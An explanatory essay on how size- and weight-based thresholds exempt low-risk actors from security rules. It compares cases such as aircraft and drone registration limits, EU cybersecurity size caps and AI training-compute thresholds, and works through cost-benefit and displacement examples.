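# Thresholds that exempt low-risk actors from security rules, from aircraft weight to AI training compute

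## How a threshold exempts low-risk actors

A security threshold is a number in a law or regulation that separates the organisations that must protect something against attack from those that need not. Actors below the threshold are exempt from some or all of the duties. US rules, for example, require some aircraft operators to run a security programme only if their aircraft weigh more than 12,500 pounds, and comparable thresholds exist for chemical plants and power stations. Since 2023 lawmakers have also used thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), usually based on the computation used to produce a model. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act, and it was 10^26 in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

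Such an exemption rests on two inferences, either of which can be wrong. The regulator first infers from a low measurement, such as an aircraft's light weight or a small stock of chemicals, that the actor could do little damage. It then concludes that making the actor pay for protection is not worthwhile.

### Security rules and safety rules

Safety rules address accidents, while security rules address deliberate harm, and the same equipment often needs both. The operator of a nuclear plant has to plan for a cooling pump that wears out and for an intruder who wrecks it, though the damage may be identical. The likelihood of an accident is easier to estimate than that of an attack. Safety analysts often work with numerical probabilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in its 2022 glossary, because they can observe or model how often random events happen. The likelihood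 of an attack usually depends on what people decide to do, and the IAEA considers it "very unlikely to be quantifiable".

This matters because risk has two ingredients. One of the IAEA's definitions writes it as an expected value:

R = Σ pᵢCᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Cᵢ is a measure of its consequences. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 million, the risk is $10,000 a year. Harm potential is C alone, meaning the damage that an actor's asset could do if someone misused, stole or attacked it, regardless of how likely that is. A remote depot full of explosives has far more harm potential than a corner shop with a broken lock, even though the shop is much more likely to be burgled.

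A regulator who cannot estimate p can often still say something about C, so security thresholds mostly try to track harm potential. Because no probability exceeds 1, the expected loss from a single scenario cannot exceed C, even if the regulator has badly misjudged the attackers. But one attacker may hit many exempt targets, and attackers also respond to the rules. Displacement, an attacker's move from protected targets to exempt ones, can raise p for the exempt targets. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) describes a similar effect in ordinary business regulation, in which exempt small firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption channels harmful activity towards them.

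### Why regulators rely on proxies

Harm potential is easier to judge than the chance of an attack, but judging it properly still means looking at each actor, and there are usually too many to do that. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares seven US security regimes. One of them, the health-privacy law HIPAA, covers more than a million care providers, insurers and related businesses. The investigative staff responsible for it shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60. That is too few to inspect every organisation routinely, so the health department relies on random audits, complaints and reports of data breaches.

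Asking actors to assess themselves is cheaper, but the RAND study gives reason to distrust their answers. In HIPAA's early years, the department relied mainly on self-assessment. When it began auditing a sample of organisations on its own initiative, it found widespread noncompliance, and many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The audits measured compliance rather than how dangerous each organisation was, but a firm that misjudges its own defences may well misjudge its hazards too.

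So regulators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot observe directly. An April 2025 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI described the goal of a threshold as a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk. Because the correlation is imperfect, a threshold exempts some high-risk actors and covers some low-risk ones.

A speed limit can be over-inclusive, covering harmless actors, and under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal rules come to miss their purposes, takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A 55-mile-an-hour limit is meant to make people drive safely, and it uses speed as a proxy. An alert driver doing 60 on an empty road in good weather breaks the rule but endangers hardly anyone. An exhausted driver doing 50 in fog obeys it and may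 kill somebody. Legislators accept both errors because "drive safely" would be much harder to follow and to enforce consistently.

Raising the limit to 65 would free more careful drivers, but also more reckless ones. Changing the number reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better measure, such as a limit that varies with the weather, and better measures tend to cost more to apply.

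Under-inclusion does more damage in a security rule than in a speed limit, because opponents look for gaps to exploit, while few motorists look for ways to drive dangerously below the limit. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the Soviet Union then fielded missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so legally they had never been in orbit. The missiles could also evade the American early-warning system. The two governments agreed on a better-drafted ban in 1979.

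### The four parts of a threshold rule

Any rule of this kind contains four separate decisions, and people who argue about "the threshold" are often arguing about different ones.

- The measure: the quantity that serves as proxy, together with a method for measuring it. An aircraft's weight is a measure, and so is a stock of chemicals or a firm's staff.
- The number: the value at which duties begin or change. Strictly speaking, this alone is the threshold.
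- The duties: what actors above the number must do. They may all start at once or rise in steps. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, sorts providers into low, moderate and high tiers according to what a breach could do.
- The route for exceptions: a way to correct the proxy in particular cases. Through designation a regulator can bring a dangerous actor under the rules although it is below the number. Some rules also let harmless actors above the number out.

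One part of a threshold rule can make up for weaknesses in another. A low threshold does little harm to low-risk companies if those above it only have to send the regulator a form, but it may put some out of business if they have to hire armed guards. A crude measure is more tolerable when the regulator has the power and staff to designate the cases it misses.

### Harm potential and ability to pay

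Mitch and colleagues found that the regimes they compared follow a principle of proportionality, in which regulators adjust requirements to an actor's level of risk and its operational capacity. These two reasons for lighter requirements call for different measures. Weight, quantity and generating capacity are proxies for how much harm an actor could cause, since a heavier aircraft hits harder and a bigger tank can release more gas. Staff and revenue are proxies for an actor's ability to pay.

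The case for the second kind rests on fixed costs. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, models the cost of complying with a regulation as

Total cost = FC + f(size)

where FC is the part that stays the same however large the firm is, and f(size) is the part that grows with it. The average cost per unit of size is then FC/size + f(size)/size, and the first of these terms falls as the firm grows. Suppose that a security plan costs $100,000 to write, whoever writes it. For a company of 2,000 people that is $50 a head, and for a company of 20 it is $5,000. The complaint is a familiar one in practice. The RAND study cites start-ups with fewer than 50 employees that regard US security rules for defence contractors as a barrier to entering the market.

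Bradford's model supports exempting small firms under every set of assumptions he tries, although he finds the case more ambiguous once he adds the cost of administering the exemptions and other practical complications. But he assumes that the benefits of regulation are generally proportional to the size of the firm. This is plausible for factory smoke, since a small factory emits less, but much less plausible for security, where a firm with a handful of staff may look after something a whole country depends on.

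The European Union adopted a uniform "size-cap rule" in its cybersecurity law NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). Under the previous directive, each member state had identified the important operators itself, and the results diverged widely. Recital 7, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's online guide, gives this reason for the change. The directive lists sectors in two annexes and covers any organisation in them that is at least medium-sized by the EU's standard definition. Under that definition, a firm stops being small once it has 50 staff, or once its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. ILR's *Scope and field of application*, a guide from Luxembourg's regulator, states that companies above the cap are covered by default.

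A headcount contains no information about what an attack on the firm would do to everyone else, and the directive needs a long list of exceptions to make up for that. Regardless of size, it applies to:

- providers of public communications networks and services
- trust service providers, which issue such things as electronic signatures
- the registries and name servers that direct internet traffic to the right address
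- the sole provider in a member state of a service essential to society or the economy
- entities whose disruption could significantly affect public safety, security or health, or could cause serious systemic risk.

Other exceptions cover critical entities and public administration. The exceptions also affect which of two tiers a firm falls into. Firms in the first annex that exceed the medium-sized ceilings count as "essential" and are supervised more closely, while most others count as "important". Name-server companies are essential even if they have only three employees, whereas a manufacturer with thousands of employees is normally only important because it falls under the second annex.

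Several of these exceptions depend directly on potential harm, which a member state has to assess case by case. The old method of identifying firms individually therefore survives for small firms, while the size rule decides most cases. This seems sensible, provided that someone actively looks for the critical small firms. The directive requires member states to list the entities it covers and to review the list at least every two years.

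### What training compute measures

The proxy in AI law needs more explanation than weight or headcount. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. To train the model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training, so security duties for AI developers concentrate on guarding them. Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, and such a model is called an open-weight model.

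Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. One FLOP is, for instance, a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's speed would then correspond to the car's speed.

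Heim and Koessler (2024) work through an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, to reach 10^25 operations. Real training runs need more chips or more time because the chips run below their rated speed.

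Compute has been a useful proxy because, so far, more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are off. As loss falls, performance on practical tasks tends to improve, though unevenly, with what Pistillo and colleagues call "occasional surprising leaps". Capability is in turn related to potential harm, since a model that is better at programming is probably also better at breaking into computers. All of these relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. It also becomes less reliable over time, as improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

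Even the total training compute depends on what work is counted. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers often refine a model further, for example by fine-tuning it on selected material. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They would still count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The last reason holds only while that share stays small. In a recital to the AI Act, the EU's legislators instead included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

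A compute threshold, which is stated in training compute, resembles both kinds of proxy. Compute tracks a model's capability, and so its potential for harm, but it also tracks spending, since training a leading model costs millions of dollars. Pistillo and colleagues count it as an advantage that such a threshold exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers. The overlap is convenient while dangerous models are expensive to make. If they become cheap, a rule that exempts small developers will also exempt some who make dangerous models.

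A capability threshold is based on what a model is shown to be able to do, such as giving serious help with a weapon. This is much closer to potential harm than compute is, but it is harder to apply because evaluators need a model to test and have to agree on what the tests show. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outside party, such as the company supplying the chips, can check it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a simple first filter that decides who is examined more closely but does not establish who is safe. Capability tests on the models above the line would then help to decide which protective measures each one needs.

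*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target uses and impacts, and use technical proxies sparingly and only after weighing the alternatives. This is persuasive for a rule about automated hiring, for example, because the regulator can examine the hiring. It is harder to follow when the rule requires developers to keep a model from being stolen. They have to protect the weights before any theft, and a thief would decide how to use them without reporting to a regulator.

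## Judging whether an exemption is justified

An exemption makes sense when protecting the exempt actors would cost more than it would save. For a single actor, the regulator should impose a duty if

p × H × e > C

where p is the probability of an attack in a given year, H is the actor's harm potential, e is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of compliance. (The IAEA's formula used C for consequences. From here on it means cost.)

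The share e counts only the protection that the rule adds, so it is small for a bank that would guard its vault anyway. It tends to be larger where an attack would mainly hurt outsiders. Mitch and colleagues give this as the reason for security rules at chemical and nuclear plants, whose owners may have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that falls mostly on the public. C includes spending on guards and software, as well as the products society loses if the duty drives a useful firm out of business.

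### A worked example

A regulator usually doesn't know which actors are dangerous, so it has to apply the test to groups. Take a hypothetical rule that costs each actor $100,000 a year and halves the harm to be expected from attacks. Some actors hold an asset that could do $1 billion of harm, and each of these capable actors faces a 1% chance of attack per year. The rest could do no serious harm. Below the proposed threshold 0.1% of actors are capable, and above it 30% are. The average yearly benefit of covering an actor is then

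- below the threshold: 0.001 × 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $5,000
- above the threshold: 0.30 × 0.01 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $1.5 million.

The exemption passes a cost-benefit test because the savings from covering the lower group would be only a twentieth of the cost, compared with 15 times the cost for the upper group.

The exemption passes because the share of capable actors differs so much between the two sides of the threshold. If the share were 5% on both sides, the benefit would be $250,000 everywhere and the regulator should cover everyone. If it were 1% on both sides, the benefit would be $50,000 and the regulator should cover no one. A threshold is useful only if expected harm rises with the proxy from below the cost of compliance to above it.

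The example needs a value for p, which regulators can seldom estimate. They can partly avoid this problem by calculating how likely an attack would have to be to justify the rule. The probability would have to be about 1 in 1,500 per year for each capable actor above the threshold, and 1 in 5 below it. A regulator who is confident that p lies between those figures can set the threshold without a more precise estimate. The range is this wide only because the proxy separates the groups so well, and with a poorer proxy the regulator would need a much better estimate of p.

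Thresholds also suit industries where a few large firms do most of the business. Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, point out that a size limit can then cover most production without the agency having to deal with many small producers. This is nearly enough to justify exempting small polluters, because their share of the damage is roughly their share of the output. In security, however, small firms' share of the business may understate their share of the risk, because an attacker can choose to target the exempt ones.

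### When attackers move to exempt targets

So far the example has held p constant. Suppose now that there are 1,000 actors above the threshold and 10,000 below it. The upper group contains 300 capable actors, who suffer about three attacks a year between them. The lower group contains ten, who together suffer one attack in ten years. If the new rule led attackers to give up on the 300 and turn to the ten, the yearly probability for each of the ten would rise from 1% to about 30%. The benefit of covering an exempt actor would become

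0.001 × 0.30 × $1 billion × 0.5 = $150,000

which is more than the $100,000 it costs, so the exemption now fails.

Displacement also undermines the case for the duties above the threshold. The 1,000 covered actors spend a total of $100 million a year, but there are still about three attacks a year, each doing $1 billion of harm to others. The $1.5 million benefit per covered actor exists only if blocked attackers give up instead of moving to another target.

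Displacement has this effect only when it is severe. In the example, the exemption remains justified until nearly two-thirds of the attacks on the upper group have moved. How many would move depends partly on what the attackers want. Someone who wants any large stock of explosives will take the least guarded one, whereas a spy after one company's designs gains nothing by stealing from another company. It also depends on whether attackers can find the ten capable actors among the 10,000 below the threshold. If they can, the regulator may be able to find them too, and covering those ten would cost $1 million a year, compared with $1 billion for covering all 10,000. So when displacement makes an exemption unjustified, designating the dangerous exceptions may be a better response than lowering the threshold.

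The 30% is an assumption, but there is firmer evidence of a related shift, in which the harmful business itself moves to exempt firms. Kaplow cites Becker and Henderson's finding that US production moved towards new, small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality.

### Kaplow's model of exemptions

In Kaplow's model, firms differ in how cheaply they can produce. The government can observe a firm's output but not its efficiency. Each unit of output causes harm h₀ to outsiders if the firm is unregulated and h₁ if it is regulated. Regulation reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it, so h₁ is less than h₀ but above zero. A regulated firm pays a fixed compliance cost plus an amount per unit. All firms sell at the same constant price, and the government either has no administrative costs or passes them on to the firms. The rule exempts every firm whose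 output is at or below a limit L.

Firms fall into three groups. The most efficient produce well above the exemption threshold, L, and comply with the rule. The least efficient produce less than L, so the rule does not affect them. Those in between produce exactly L, because producing one more unit would require them to pay the full cost of compliance.

If the government raises L a little, two things happen. First, some regulated firms that were barely willing to comply cut their output from some quantity Q to the limit and become exempt. Each of them changes the total harm by

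h₀L − h₁Q

which can be positive or negative. Imagine a regulated firm that makes 100 units and does $1 of harm with each, or $100 in all. If it drops to a limit of 60 units and each unregulated unit does $3 of harm, the total rises to $180. If an unregulated unit does only $1.50, the total falls to $90, and the public is safer because the firm has escaped the rule. Second, the firms already at the limit expand to the new one. The extra output of the least efficient among them earns almost no profit and still does harm, so society loses by it. The more efficient ones may earn enough to outweigh the harm.

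Compliance costs do not directly enter this calculation in the model. A firm on the margin is indifferent between complying and shrinking to the limit, so the compliance cost it would save by shrinking equals the profit it would lose by selling less. The two cancel out, leaving only the change in harm. Compliance costs still matter indirectly because they determine which firms are on the margin, but the direction of that effect is unclear. Kaplow concludes that more expensive regulation does not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is. Greater harm from unregulated output favours a lower limit, as does a regulation that removes more of that harm.

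This seems to contradict the p × H × e test, in which a higher C always counts in favour of exemption. They differ because the test treats the actors' behaviour as fixed, while Kaplow lets it change in response to the exemption. His result is a reason not to estimate the saving from an exemption by multiplying today's number of small firms by the cost of compliance.

Kaplow's model has no attackers and assumes that harm rises in step with output. It fits security rules well enough when the proxy is itself the source of danger. A depot that halves its stock of explosives to get under a limit becomes less dangerous. But a software company that stops hiring at 49 people to stay exempt still holds the same passwords for the same hospitals, so the exemption reduces protection without the benefit that Kaplow finds in shrinking.

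Kaplow also points out that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns and small firms often have less reputation to lose. This problem with exempting them may matter more for security than the model does. He cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries where firms faced liability. A firm with $2 million in assets loses at most $2 million from an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Economists often use this gap between damage and assets to explain why regulation is needed in addition to lawsuits, yet the firms with the widest gap are often exempt from the regulation.

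### Firms that stay just below a limit

The clustering that Kaplow predicts is easy to see in France, where a set of labour laws begins to apply when a firm has 50 workers. The firm must then create a works council, set up a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 workers, followed by a sharp drop at 50. There was no such bulge in the United States, where firms of that size did not take on these duties.

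Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the laws from the distribution of firm sizes. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks near 50 workers and continues at a lower level for larger firms. A one-off cost would explain why firms hold back near the limit, but it would not make firms of several hundred workers smaller than expected. The lower line therefore suggests a cost that grows with each worker, which they estimated as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. This is a problem for the usual defence of small-firm exemptions, on which Bradford's model also relies, because it assumes that much of the burden is fixed.

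The estimated total loss is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could fall freely. Small firms gained, because they paid lower wages without bearing the duties, and workers lost most. These totals should not be applied to security rules, because much of the loss comes from rigid French wages and the model treats the duties as a tax, leaving out any benefit from the safety committees. The avoidance behaviour is more likely to carry over. A manager who won't hire a fiftieth worker to avoid a works council would presumably also stay below a threshold to avoid a security audit.

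A rule may still be working even if many actors stay just below its threshold. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found evidence that American livestock farms adjusted their size to avoid rules aimed at large operations. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025) matched the regulatory records of Iowa hog farms with data from pollution monitors downstream. It estimated that federal rules introduced in 2003 for the largest farms had lowered ammonia concentrations downstream of them by 6 to 8 percentage points. To judge such a rule, a regulator has to weigh the cleaner water downstream of large farms against any extra pollution from those that stayed small.

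### Small firms in US security regimes

Unlike these studies, the RAND comparison concerns security. It covers seven US regimes, from nuclear plants to payment cards, and suggests that regulators more often adjust duties than waive them. Mitch and colleagues describe two common methods besides sorting organisations into tiers. First, some regimes set an outcome, such as a secure perimeter, and let each organisation decide how to achieve it. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one laboratory can control access to that building instead of fencing the whole campus. Second, agencies must assess the likely costs of mandatory rules before imposing them, as the homeland security department did for chemical plants.

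Flexible rules can make compliance harder for small firms. An organisation that may choose its own safeguards must first assess its risks and then write a plan that will satisfy an inspector, which is hard without security staff. Small health-care providers told auditors that they struggled with the risk assessments HIPAA required. One security manager the RAND team interviewed found the detailed, prescriptive rules for classified information easier to follow, although other interviewees thought such rules too rigid. In the test, a flexible standard can lower C for a company with a security department and raise it for one without.

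Many small defence contractors say that the rules keep them out of the market, but a subcontractor with 20 employees may hold the same weapon drawings as one with 20,000, in which case its harm potential is no smaller. Where the government could not reduce the requirements, it has offered small businesses free counselling and compliance training. This support lowers C without reducing protection, and regulators should probably consider it before an exemption whenever the proxy measures only ability to pay.

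The government tried letting contractors certify themselves, which is cheap. In 2019 auditors checked a sample and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The defence department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment, which gives better assurance but costs small firms more.

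In some networks, a member's size is a poor guide to the harm an attack on it could do. Mitch and colleagues call the poorly protected members of such networks weak links. An electricity company that neglects its security can endanger the grid that all the others use, and a careless shop can expose card data and leave banks elsewhere to deal with the consequences. Industry bodies in both sectors drew up common requirements for their members without waiting for the government. For a weak link, H is the damage to the network, so an exemption based on the firm's own size would leave out some of the actors that most need to be covered.

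The RAND comparison cannot show whether lighter duties for small firms leave the public equally safe, because there was too little public data on the covered organisations' security performance to say which regimes protect best. Its evidence on proportionality is about how the regimes work and what firms complain about.

### The start-up argument in AI

Supporters of compute thresholds often argue that they help start-ups. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, makes this case against California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead of the computation behind it. Assessing actual risks means testing for dangerous capabilities, which is slow and expensive. Without some threshold, every developer would have to test every new model, and only the largest companies could afford that.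 Like Heim and Koessler, the article therefore proposes using compute only as a first filter, with the government restricting only the models that tests then show to be dangerous.

Part of this argument is about affordability and part is about risk, and they deserve different weight. Requiring a test that a start-up cannot afford does harm, which may be serious if a promising company is lost, but the start-up's lack of money does not make its model any safer. The claim about risk is that small developers' models are very unlikely to have the capabilities in question, because these will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If that is true, testing the small models has almost no benefit and the exemption is easily justified. Otherwise, the exemption exposes the public to a risk so that a company can save money.

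Transformer's claim is about the first appearance of a dangerous capability. The article doesn't discuss how to handle the capability once better algorithms let smaller developers reach it, which is when displacement becomes a threat to protection against theft. While only three heavily guarded companies have a model that can help to build a weapon, a thief must get past one of them, but once a lightly guarded start-up has an equivalent model, the thief can target the start-up instead.

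The article answers several objections to using compute as the filter:

- Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 showed that capability may depend less on training compute than it used to. Transformer replies that regulators could also count the computation used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) or for running the model, or could add a clause covering any model of similar capability. It admits that this is "a bit of a fudge", and the similarity clause does bring back some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid.
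- Developers might hide a large training run by spreading it over many sites. The reply is that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to the government with a good chance of being caught. That is plausible at such prices and less so if the price falls.
- Other measures might track risk better. Transformer considers the number of users, demonstrated impact and money spent, and argues that all of them are less closely related to a model's performance and that many become known only after release.

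AI regulators may not need a proxy at all. Proxies are most useful when there are too many actors to examine individually. Mitch and colleagues, who themselves sketch security tiers based on training compute, note that the leading AI developers are few enough for a more tailored approach. A regulator could examine each of them, but it would still need a way to notice when a new company joined the group. An easy-to-apply threshold could be useful for that purpose alone.

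How accurately a proxy must track risk depends on what the rule does to those it covers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive and needs careful cost-benefit analysis, though they concede that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. A duty to register large models is process regulation. If its threshold is badly placed, some companies will fill in an unnecessary form, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms from AI.

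The worked example supports this, with a qualification. An exempt actor had an expected loss of $10,000 a year before any protection, so a $100,000 duty would cost more than it could save. A $500 form pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 5%. But registering a model does not stop anyone from stealing it, so the form achieves this reduction only if officials use it to find the few dangerous actors and then do something about them.

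Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that even process rules are too burdensome by arguing that such duties are generally much lighter than substantive ones. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on their list, such as risk assessments. This is a fair answer for those three companies, but not for a start-up that has made no such promise and has no team to carry it out. The list of 15 policies also includes independent risk assessments, which cost far more than filling in a form. Regulators could reasonably require registration and a short description of security measures above a low threshold, and outside assessments only above a higher one.

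Others worry that information gathered today will become the basis for heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democracy should not be shielded from evidence about the products it uses. The reply is convincing for new laws but weaker where officials can add duties to an existing threshold on their own authority, because a threshold set when the only duty was to file a harmless form may then determine who must pay for guards. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a new cost-benefit test whenever the duties attached to a threshold become heavier.

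## Setting a threshold by weight: drones, private aircraft and ships

Anyone with a set of scales can check an object's weight, and a heavier object does more damage than a lighter one at the same speed. Choosing the limit is harder. A regulator can derive it from a model of the harm it wants to prevent, or borrow it from an existing rule. The 250-gram limit for drones came from a published calculation. The US government took its 12,500-pound limit for aircraft security from a definition in aviation law. Regulators later reused the drone limit in a rule meant partly for security.

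### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that the legal duty to register aircraft also applied to hobby drones. It gave a task force of 25 organisations less than 30 days to advise which drones it could exempt. The members included drone makers, pilots' associations, police chiefs, Amazon and Walmart.

The FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) contains the whole calculation behind its weight threshold. Members considered limits based on speed, payload, cameras and the ability to fly out of the pilot's sight, but chose weight because drone owners would find it easy to understand. They modelled only accidents in which a drone fails in the air and falls on someone, and left out collisions with other aircraft because they had no data on them.

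The first part of the calculation finds the weight at which a falling drone becomes too dangerous:

1. The task force set the danger level at 80 joules of kinetic energy, the energy of a moving object. According to a 2012 report from the research organisation MITRE, an object that hits someone's head with that much energy has a 30% chance of killing them.
2. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its speed V then follows from mg = ½ρSC_dV². Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area the drone presents to the air, and C_d is its drag coefficient, which is lower for streamlined shapes. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres (10 cm by 20 cm) and a drag coefficient of 0.3.
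3. For a 250-gram drone the task force put the speed at 25 metres per second, or about 57 miles an hour. The kinetic energy is then ½mV² = ½ × 0.25 × 25², or about 78 joules. Without rounding the speed down, it is about 83 joules, slightly above the danger level.

Combining the two formulas gives an energy of m²g/(ρSC_d), so a drone twice as heavy but of the same size and shape hits with four times the energy. An energy of 80 joules corresponds to a mass of 245 grams, so 250 grams is a fair rounding.

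The second part estimates how often such a drone would kill someone on the ground:

P = S × D × E × L / T

D is the number of people per square metre, E is the fraction of them who are outdoors and exposed, L is the chance that a hit is fatal, and T is the average number of flight hours between failures. The task force assumed a dense city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them exposed, and one failure every 100 hours:

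P = 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10^-8

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force put the acceptable risk for commercial airlines at about 10^-9 per flight hour and the actual risk in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) at about 5 × 10^-5. It judged a risk between the two acceptable.

This second calculation is consistent with the 250-gram limit but gives it little support, because weight hardly affects the result. The force of the impact enters only through L, which cannot exceed 1. If every hit were fatal, P would rise to 1.6 × 10^-7, still about 300 times lower than the figure for general aviation. Even a drone with ten times the area that killed everyone it hit would pass easily. The limit therefore depends on the earlier decision to accept a 30% chance of death from a blow to the head, which was a judgement about what the public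 should tolerate.

Members disagreed about the 250-gram threshold. Some thought it was too low because it would force people to register toys, which would make the scheme look silly and reduce compliance. Others wanted no exemption at all. Several pointed out that other countries had set or were considering limits of 1 or 2 kilograms. They also said that small and medium birds, which average four pounds, very rarely cause fatal air accidents, although billions of them fly in the same airspace as aircraft.

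The low limit of 250 grams was easier to accept because owners had to do so little to register. The task force recommended a free online form for a name and address, and one registration number that owners could mark on all their drones. It presented the limit and the form as a single package. The FAA (2015) published an interim registration rule that December, with the 250-gram limit and nearly all of the other recommendations.

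### DJI's case for 2.2 kilograms

A year later two researchers at DJI, the world's largest drone company, argued that the limit was almost ten times too low. DJI had sat on the task force and stood to gain from lighter regulation. *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today’s Drone Regulations* (2017), a press item republished by the US defence information centre DSIAC, called their paper thorough but "self-serving". Some of the paper's arguments are strong, though DJI's interest is a reason to check them carefully.

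In *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system), Stockwell and Schulman (2016) began by raising the task force's drag coefficient. The task force had used 0.3, which is typical of a sports car. A quadcopter with four propellers sticking out is closer to a cube, which has a coefficient of about 1. With that coefficient, a falling 250-gram drone has only 25 joules of energy, and a drone reaches the 80-joule limit at about 450 grams, or 550 grams if heavier drones are assumed to have a larger area. They also cited preliminary research suggesting that a drone may pass on as little as a third of its energy, because it tends to rotate on impact. This brought their figure to 1.1 kilograms, though the formula gives about 950 grams unless the drone's area is larger still.

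They then traced the source of the 80-joule figure. MITRE had taken its curve of energy against lethality from a British defence ministry report on explosions. The ministry had taken it from a US explosives safety board, which had relied on a guide to missile testing. The data behind that guide came from a 1968 study of how many people a nuclear war would kill. Its researchers had experimental results mostly for objects lighter than 10 grams, and extrapolated them to objects of up to 50 kilograms. They also assumed that hospitals would no longer exist, so they counted 10% of superficial wounds as fatal. None of the later reports had tested the curve independently.

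Stockwell and Schulman compared the curve with police records of beanbag rounds and similar "less-lethal" ammunition to show that it overstates the danger. These projectiles carry roughly 160 to 250 joules, so according to the curve they should kill 80% to 95% of the people they hit. A US justice department study of 373 incidents recorded 782 injuries and eight deaths, or about one death for every 100 injuries. Cricketers and baseball players also face balls carrying more than 140 joules, often without protection.

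These comparisons are good evidence against applying the curve to every kind of impact, but weaker evidence about a drone falling on someone's head. Police officers generally aim such rounds at the body, and manufacturers design them not to kill. The paper's comparison with wartime rifle bullets, which killed about 30% of the soldiers they hit, is even weaker evidence, because a bullet injures by penetrating the body.

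Stockwell and Schulman's criticism of the 250-gram threshold is more convincing than their case for 2.2 kilograms. They reach 2.2 kilograms by setting a new danger level of 200 joules, at which they expect about 1% of hits to be fatal, using their higher drag coefficient, and assuming that only a third of the energy reaches the victim. The calculation also requires a drone with an area of about 0.065 square metres, more than three times the task force's figure. Altering any of these inputs changes the result by hundreds of grams. Like the task force, they leave out collisions with aircraft, an omission that matters more when the drone is nearly nine times as heavy.

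It also confirms that the second calculation can settle little. The estimated risk ranges from 10^-13 deaths per flight hour with optimistic inputs, such as an experienced pilot in an empty park, to 10^-2 with pessimistic ones, such as a novice flying a larger drone over a crowded beach. Most of this 100-billion-fold difference comes from where and how people fly.

### From falling drones to Remote ID

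All members of the task force agreed that the 250-gram limit was "for registration purposes only" and that the FAA should not use it for operating restrictions or new categories unless safety concerns required action. (Stockwell and Schulman quote this warning but leave out the exception for safety concerns.) By the end of 2016, the European Union's aviation safety agency had nevertheless put the same limit in a draft regulation on drone operations, and news reports suggested that Canada and Russia were considering it too.

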